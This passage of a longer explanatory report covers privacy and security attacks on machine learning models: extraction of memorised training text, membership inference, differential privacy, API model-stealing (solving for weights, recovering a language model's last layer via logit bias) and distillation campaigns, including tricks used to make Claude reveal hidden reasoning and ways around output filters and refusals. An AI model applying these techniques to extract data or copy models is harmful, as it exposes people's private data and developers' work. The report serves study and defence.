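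To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so guessing explains only a small part of the result.

The amount testers find also depends on how much of the original they supply. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the preceding text and 65% when given 450. Cooper and colleagues found that the memorised share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when they supplied 800 tokens instead of 50. Because the developer has the training text to supply, it is better placed to find out what a model has memorised than an outsider who doesn't have the text.

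An attacker can recover a text that is rare on the web if it is repeated in one place. GPT-2 reproduced a random 87-character string that appeared in only one document, where it was repeated ten times. Similarly, the phone number at the bottom of a customer's emails may appear nowhere else in the provider's data but occur hundreds of times, once in every message the customer sent.

### Do weak membership results mean that large models leak little?

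There is a reasonable case that an attacker can recover little about any one page of a large language model's training data. The model typically trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so any one page has little influence on the weights. Hayes and colleagues could not get an AUC of 0.7 under ordinary training conditions, even with 128 shadow models. An outsider who can't afford to train any shadow models should do worse. AI companies have made the related argument in copyright cases that their models contain only "statistical correlations" and not copies of particular works.

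The extracted books show that this can't be true of every text. The two kinds of evidence are compatible because extraction tests whether the model can reproduce a text, while membership inference depends on how the model would change if one record were missing. Suppose a thousand web pages quote the opening of *1984*. Removing one of them would hardly affect the model, so an attacker could not tell whether that page was in the training set, even if the model could reproduce the passage perfectly.

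A text can also be easy to identify as training data but hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA considered most likely to be in one model's training set, and 713 of them were. They calculated that even the easiest of those texts to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between a text's exposure to membership inference and its exposure to extraction, so a developer cannot use a test for one to judge the other.

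The membership results also may not hold for larger models, since the largest model in the experiments had 1 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 70B has 70 times as many. Weak membership results are good evidence that a record which appears once in a vast pretraining set is hard to detect, but they are much less informative about records that a developer repeats, or about small fine-tuning sets that a model is trained on many times.

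An average extraction rate can be just as misleading. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, so it would meet a standard that capped the average at 1%. Yet anyone who downloads the model can use it to generate a nearly complete Harry Potter novel.

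## What protects training data from recovery, and what does it cost?

Leaving a record out of the training data and training with differential privacy are the only protections guaranteed to hold even when an attacker has the model's weights. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, but it greatly reduces performance. Google's VaultGemma, the largest open language model trained this way from the start, does about as well on standard tests as ordinary models from five years earlier. Measures that reduce performance less also lower the risk, but nobody can say in advance by how much for a particular record.

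### Changing the data before training

An attacker can't recover a record that the developer never collected. The email provider's spam filter might work just as well without any mail from clinics. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises them to check how a developer chose its sources, whether it excluded inappropriate ones, and whether it considered pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and similar details. Software can find most phone numbers and email addresses because they follow a pattern, but a letter about a rare disease may identify the patient without containing either.

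Text that is repeated in training data is easier to memorise and more exposed to membership inference. Deduplication reduces this repetition, so *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) treats it as a privacy measure as well as a way to clean data.

Deduplication has to remove repeated passages, not just repeated documents. If a customer's phone number appears at the bottom of 300 different emails, deleting duplicate emails leaves all 300 copies of the number in place. Developers also repeat documents on purpose so that a model learns more from their better sources. Even text that appears only once can still be recovered. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which developers should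 never train on.

### The definition of differential privacy

Suppose the email provider trains its filter twice, once with the clinic's letter in the data and once without it. If the two filters are nearly indistinguishable, nobody can learn much about the letter from either. Differential privacy makes this a requirement on the training procedure, which must include some randomness so that the same data can produce many different models.

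*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition. Call the procedure M, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. For every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With an ε of 0.1, the probability can rise by about 11%, and with an ε of 1, it can rise by a factor of 2.7. δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each letter in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition. With a million letters and a δ of one in a million, it would expose one letter on average.

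The inequality must hold for every pair of datasets, so it protects the most unusual record as well as the typical one. The same ε applies whatever an attacker later does with the model, including studying stolen weights for years, because no computation can weaken the guarantee without using the original data.

The guarantee doesn't cover facts that a model would have learned anyway. It would not have stopped the warfarin attack, for example.

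### Training with clipping and noise

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes how a model learns from each batch of examples:

1. The program picks a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient g for each example and shortens any that is longer than a limit C, replacing g with g · min(1, C / ‖g‖). Researchers call this clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every component of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ · C.
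4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, gives the total ε and δ over all the batches. The developer chooses σ and the number of batches to keep these totals within a set budget.

If C is 1 and the clinic's letter has a gradient of length 12, clipping shortens the gradient to 1. The letter can then move the sum no further than a routine delivery notice could, and the noise helps to hide whether the letter was included. Both steps also make the filter worse. Clipping weakens the effect of the rare examples the filter could learn most from, and noise pushes the weights in random directions.

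Larger batches help because the program adds noise to the sum, so each example's share of it shrinks as the batch grows. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how large a batch may need to be. The model has about a billion weights and was trained with a σ of 0.61, so the noise has a total length of about 19,000 times C, the length of the longest gradient that clipping allows. Divided by a batch of 1,000 examples, the noise would still be 19 times C. Google used batches of about 518,000, which reduced it to roughly 4% of C.

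This takes a lot of computing. At 1,024 tokens per example, 100,000 batches of that size contain about 53 trillion tokens, while the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter works out to 20 billion for this model. Developers often train small models without privacy protection on far more tokens than the rule suggests too, so privacy explains only part of the difference.

### What ε means for membership inference

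The definition puts a direct limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models for which an attack on the clinic's letter would answer "member". If the letter was in the training data, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the same probability is the false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table gives the limit for an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, with δ small enough to ignore.

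| ε | e^ε | Largest share of members the attack can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

For ε = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298%, which excludes nothing because an attack can't find more than 100% of members. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97%, which is hardly better. LiRA, the strong attack on photograph classifiers, found 8.4% of members at this false-positive rate. A guarantee with ε = 4 would have excluded that result, but one with ε = 8 would not.

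A high ε doesn't show that a model leaks. The limit covers the best possible attack on the most exposed record, and the noise may still defeat real attacks that are much weaker. But the developer is then relying on tests instead of a proof. A standard that required "differential privacy" without setting a maximum ε would let a developer comply with a guarantee that rules out almost no leakage.

### VaultGemma

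Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in nine billion. No larger model with private pretraining appears to have followed in 2026.

An ε of 2 is strong for a language model, but it applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence can hold several short documents or part of a long one, so a novel of 100,000 tokens spans about 100 sequences. If a text appears in k sequences, the guarantee weakens to an ε of about 2k. Google's sampling put most documents into the mixture no more than twice, for an ε of up to about 4, but some went in up to seven times, which raises it to about 14. Someone whose phone number appears on hundreds of web pages therefore gets no meaningful guarantee.

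Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. The team detected no memorisation in VaultGemma and some in every ordinary Gemma model. Longer prompts reveal more memorised text, so this result alone does not prove that VaultGemma memorised nothing.

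The loss of quality is clearest in comparison with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. The figures are percentage scores.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

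VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge. This is expected because clipping and noise suppress details that appear in only a few documents, whether those details are private or general knowledge. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) links private training to the related problem of models making up facts.

A developer can avoid most of the drawbacks of private training by starting with an ordinary pretrained model and using private training only for fine-tuning. This is a sensible choice for a hospital with a few thousand patient records, since those are the records it has to protect. But the method does not protect the pretraining data. Google's team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model still contains anything it memorised during pretraining.

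### Filters, refusals and rate limits

Companies that offer a model through an API can also try to block memorised text in the model's answers. A filter might compare each answer with an index of the training data and block any that matches for 50 tokens in a row. This catches exact copies, but a user may get past it by asking for the passage in another language or with a symbol between the words. The company also has to protect the index, because it is derived from the training data.

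Refusals hide memorised text without removing it, and the researchers who extracted books from commercial chatbots got around them.

Rate limits work better against attacks that need many attempts. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, an extraction that needs 230,000 attempts would take more than seven months. A limit does little to protect text that the model repeats within a few requests.

Filters and rate limits run outside the model, so they do not protect training data from someone who has the weights. The EDPB similarly notes that measures applied to outputs may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries without affecting direct extraction from the model.

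### Removing a record after training

If a customer asks the email provider to delete a letter, the reliable solution is to retrain the filter without it. Machine unlearning needs less computation, but it has failed to remove the effects of poisoned data, which suggests it may also fail to protect privacy. The filter's test scores could look normal after "unlearning" even if an attacker can still detect or extract the letter.

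A model that has unlearned one web page may still reproduce its contents if it was also trained on other pages that quote it. Developers also cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them to look for what changed.

### When a model counts as personal data

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. The EDPB answered in December that such a model isn't always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters even if it wasn't designed to reveal it. Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

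A model passes the EDPB's test only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both "insignificant". This applies to every person in the training data, so a model fails if one patient's record comes out in full, even if the average extraction rate is low.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the available technology. They may expect less testing of a model that only employees can reach than of one that anybody can download, but they must also consider leaks and unintended reuse. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The opinion lists differential privacy among the measures that may help, but doesn't name an acceptable ε. It gives no figure for "insignificant"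 either, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

A developer who cannot document effective measures may also be in breach of the GDPR's accountability rules, whatever the model really contains.

### Two courts on what a model contains

Two copyright courts gave apparently conflicting answers to a similar question in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The regional court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters, as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), and that exactly how memorisation works was irrelevant. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers as copies. The EU's exception for text and data mining covered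 the creation of the training dataset but not these copies.

Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. The judge ruled that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an "infringing copy" under British law, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights in Britain would have infringed copyright, and never argued that the model stored its pictures. The Munich court, by contrast, had evidence of lyrics that the models had produced from simple prompts. The extraction experiments give both courts some support, because whether a model contains a work depends on the model and the work.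 Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised most of one novel and almost nothing of another.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed the Munich ruling, arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone can simply call up, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the higher regional court. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that the appeal had "a real prospect of success" on a point no court had considered before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear it in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

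The Munich chamber applied its reasoning to music in July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose software generates songs. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reproduces the court's statement. GEMA had entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known works, with no instructions about melody, and the court considered the results too long and complex to match the originals by chance. It concluded that two versions of Suno's model contained the works. That judgment isn't final either.

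The EU's Court of Justice could settle for Europe whether training a model amounts to copying, but it may not do so soon. The question is part of the court's first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that Advocate General Szpunar, in a non-binding opinion of 3 November 2026, advised the judges not to answer it. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* explains that the question was hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

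Whether a model contains recoverable training data determines how carefully a company has to treat the model file. The Munich court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, so keeping a model that contains them on a German server could break the order. If the email provider's filter is anonymous, the provider can share it with partners without sharing its customers' mail, and a thief who copies it harms mainly the provider. But if an attacker could recover the clinic's letter from the weights, the file needs the same access controls, sharing rules and deletion dates as the letter.

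## How can a model be copied by querying it?

An outsider can copy the email provider's spam filter without seeing its file of weights, because every verdict the provider sells reveals something about those weights. Someone who sees a simple model's confidence scores can calculate all its weights exactly, sometimes with fewer than 50 queries. Large language models are too complicated for this, but a rival can train its own model on their answers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba alone more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026. China's government calls the American accusations baseless.

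### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to copy a logistic model, which adds up a score s and turns it into a probability p. With two inputs, the formulas are

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A customer who receives p can reverse the second formula to get s = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and the constant b. A model with d inputs has d weights, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns, as long as none of the equations can be derived from the others.

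Suppose the spam filter counts only the words "lottery" and "invoice", and an outsider sends it three very short messages.

| Message | x₁ (lottery) | x₂ (invoice) | Probability of spam | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 26.9% | −1.0 |
| "lottery" | 1 | 0 | 75.0% | 1.1 |
| "invoice" | 0 | 1 | 14.2% | −1.8 |

The empty message gives b = −1.0. Subtracting that from the other two scores gives w₁ = 2.1 and w₂ = −0.8. The outsider now has the complete filter and never has to pay for another verdict. Copying it takes the same three queries whether the provider trained it on a thousand messages or a hundred million. A filter that counts 50,000 different words would take 50,001 queries, or about $25 at the minimum price Google charged for such queries in 2016.

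Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to copy two-class models trained on public datasets. They also copied models they had set up in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, and the copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input they tested.

Small neural networks took more work to copy. Their equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to train a copy until its probabilities match the original's. Copying a network with 2,225 unknown weights took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, don't produce smooth probabilities. But their confidence values often differ from one end point to another, so an attacker can change one feature of an input at a time and see when the path through the tree changes.

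Besides saving fees, an attacker can use a copied model to prepare other attacks. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test thousands of wordings in private and send only those that pass. A copy also reduces the number of queries a reverse attack must send to the original model. The face-recognition attack described earlier would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in one dataset. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model first, with 41,216 queries, and reconstructed the faces from the copy.

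### The last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to recover exact weights from a commercial language model through its API. The attack recovered only the last layer, which produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

The model calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state. Its length, h, is the model's width. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If g is the hidden state and W is the table of weights in the last layer, the scores are

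z = W · g

Imagine a tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose last layer works like this:

z₁ = g₁

z₂ = g₂

z₃ = 2g₁ + g₂

Every prompt produces a different hidden state, but the third score always equals twice the first plus the second, so on a three-dimensional graph the scores for all prompts lie on one plane. Someone who knew nothing about the model could collect a few lists of scores, notice the plane and conclude that the width is two. Similarly, all of LLaMA 7B's lists of 32,000 scores lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions.

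The attacker sends the model more than h random prompts, where h is the model's width, and records the list of scores it returns for each. After the first h lists, every further list is a linear combination of earlier ones, apart from rounding errors, so the attacker can find the width by seeing where this starts. In a test on an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

The attacker can also use the lists to recover W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, but not W itself. A model with the last layer W · G and hidden states G⁻¹ · g would produce exactly the same scores, so the attacker cannot use the scores alone to tell the two models apart.

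Commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens' scores to make those tokens more or less likely. Together, these two features were enough. The attacker takes the likeliest token, r, as a reference and adds a large bias B to four other tokens, which lifts them into the top five. Each log-probability y equals the token's score, including any bias, minus an amount that is the same for every token. Subtraction removes that amount:

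zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

Each query reveals four scores relative to the reference, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt. The researchers attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
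| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers chose not to extract the layer where the table gives an estimate.

A thief could not run a model with this layer alone. In LLaMA 7B, it would contain about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the layers underneath, because the calculations there are not linear. The width is still useful to a competitor when the developer keeps the model's total size secret, because it is a clue to that size.

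After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can reject requests that both use the bias and ask for log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It can also replace the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which stops the attack. Both changes inconvenience honest developers, some of whom use the bias to keep a model's output in a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning.

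### What a student model learns

A company that wants a competitive chatbot doesn't need another company's exact weights. It can use distillation, with its own model as the "student" and the other company's as the "teacher". The company sends the teacher a large number of prompts, discards poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For an answer of n tokens, training lowers

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

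where each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The student needs only the text, so hiding the teacher's scores does not prevent this.

The amount of text used to copy a model can be small. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

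Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, are especially valuable for copying it. If a student model is trained only on the fact that 17 × 23 is 391, it can memorise the answer without learning anything about multiplication. A trace that splits the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51 shows a method that also works for other numbers.

An attacker can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria so that the scores could serve as rewards in training. A student model trained this way writes its own answers and learns which ones score well, so it is not limited to imitating the teacher's text.

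Distillation has limits. The student doesn't get the teacher's weights or design, and it is unlikely to improve at tasks that the prompts don't cover. According to Reuters, the process can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. The student also has to be a capable model already. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model the size of Qwen2.5-72B needs about 1.4 trillion tokens of pretraining, far more than the "billions" that US agencies accuse Chinese companies of collecting. Billions of tokens are better suited to fine-tuning, where even a few examples can change a model's behaviour, as the poisoning experiments showed.

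Anthropic warns that student models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible, because a company collecting useful answers has good reason to discard refusals. But the company could add its own safety training.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) made larger accusations against seven Chinese companies. The table gives Anthropic's minimum figures. The September figures are taken from Infobae's coverage.

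| Accusation | Company | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | June to July |

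Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from IP addresses, request metadata and similar technical clues. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and nearly half of its traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's logs.

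The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained, partly because some were not written for training. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. The consultancy Ankura (2026) adds that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved such exchanges as training data, although the exchanges often contained sensitive information. If so, a customer's private request could end up in a model's weights, and a reverse attack might recover it.

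Other American developers made similar complaints in February. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

The US government took up the accusations in a White House memo in April and gave more detail in a joint advisory on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's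 knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting this data.

Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory is weak evidence about how the company built the first R1.

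### Is it theft?

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. It also accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions.

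The ministry is right that the technique is standard. Anthropic itself says that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Chinese companies are also not the only ones that learn from a competitor's model. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. Critics also object that Anthropic trained its models on copyrighted work without permission, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026).

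Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a customer who does this without permission may be breaking a contract. In July, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collecting of outputs could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

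Ankura reports Anthropic's claim that many of the accounts were created with stolen payment cards, passwords and API keys. Using a stolen card is a crime whether or not the law allows training on a model's answers, so a standard could prohibit fraudulent access without first settling who may train on them.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither account included a measurement. A good test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, but only the companies that have the data could do this at full scale.

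Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers had a related worry that developers who rely too much on distillation may come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

### Hiding scores and limiting requests

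The simplest defence against exact copying is to return only the answer, without a confidence score. Even then, Tramèr and colleagues made copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, although they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Carlini and colleagues worked out a language model's scores without seeing any log-probabilities, as long as they could set the bias. Their best method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

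Hiding the scores also makes a service less useful. An email customer who sees spam scores can delete only the messages above 99% and check the rest by hand. If the service returns only "spam" or "not spam", the customer has to accept the provider's threshold.

Rate limits can't protect a model that an attacker can copy with 41 queries. But the attack on the last layer needed up to 40 million queries for the GPT-3.5 models, which would take one account limited to 1,000 a day about a century. An attacker with thousands of accounts can go much faster, and to stop that, the provider would have to pool records of all its customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

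Distillers already spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a keen customer might make. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A daily limit of 200 requests per account would have cut that traffic by three quarters, until the operators opened more accounts. It would also interrupt legitimate users, such as a programmer whose coding agent sends several hundred requests in an afternoon.

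### Checking identities and spotting campaigns

One customer can get around usage limits by posing as thousands, so the provider needs to know who its customers are. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It now also bans accounts run by resellers or from unsupported regions if they fail verification, according to Ankura. These checks make each account more expensive to replace, but fraudsters can pass them with stolen identities, and honest students and small firms have to hand over more personal information.

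A provider can also look for accounts that act together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs from the September advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. Tens of thousands of requests for expert data analysis from hundreds of linked accounts probably don't come from analysts, even though a single such request would be unremarkable.

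In the MiniMax case, this kind of detection found a campaign before the copied model was released, but it has not stopped distillation campaigns. Anthropic described its detection tools in February, and the largest campaign it has reported began in May or later. The proxy services adapt by mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, and one of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

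### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Some providers show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic also encrypts the original to make stolen transcripts less useful for training. But attackers have found ways to extract the reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the steps that might have led to it. Infobae reports that operators linked to Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. It also reports that Moonshot obtained the reasoning by replaying material between sessions.

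Anthropic responded by preventing new API accounts from changing a model's instructions and tools to trick it into revealing its reasoning. Developers with legitimate reasons to change these lose some flexibility. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning also find it harder to work out why an answer is wrong.

Evidence that stronger protection deters distillers is mixed. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but found its defences too hard to get past and turned to an older model. The three agencies, however, say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

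The agencies also advise companies to make stolen answers less valuable. A provider can reduce the depth of the reasoning, vary the style or quietly switch a suspected distiller to a weaker model. Distillers can test the answers they receive, and the advisory says some already have sophisticated systems for detecting such measures.

Mistakes could harm many honest customers. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. About 50,000 honest customers would get worse answers than they paid for, without knowing it. If a bank's or hospital's software depends on those answers, the secrecy is also a safety problem. A distiller would learn more from an open suspension with a right of appeal, but a wrongly accused customer could get the error corrected.

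### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints may help a provider prove that its model was copied, though they don't prevent copying. A provider can watermark text by using a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as preferred at each step, and making the model choose preferred tokens slightly more often. A student model trained on enough of this text may learn the same bias. Suppose 52% of the student's tokens are preferred, instead of the expected 50%. In a sample of 10,000 independent tokens, chance alone would produce a share that high only about once in 30,000 samples. Someone copying the model could weaken the signal by having another model rewrite the answers before training on them, and a watermark strong enough to survive might make the text worse for all users.

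A fingerprint is an unusual response that only the provider knows about. The email provider could make its filter pass a few odd messages that any other filter would block. If a rival's filter passed them too, that would suggest copying. But a student model will probably not learn these responses unless its maker happened to send the original filter similar messages. Spammers could also exploit the fingerprint if it leaked.

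Even a clear watermark match doesn't show how the copying happened. People post chatbot answers on the web, so a developer who has never queried Claude could still collect its watermarked text there and train on it.

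## How are model weights stolen, and what would prevent it?

A thief can get a model's weights by breaking into the developer's computers, bribing an employee or finding a poorly protected copy. Existing security measures can probably stop most criminals, but no company has shown it could withstand a determined attack by one of the most capable governments. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this level of protection was "currently not possible". Few thefts have been publicly reported, and in the best-known leaks the weights came from outsiders whom the developer had trusted with a copy.

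### Why one file is worth so much

A model's weights are the product of its developer's spending on data, research and computing. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's design, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that running such a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would pay for at least 200 million tokens.

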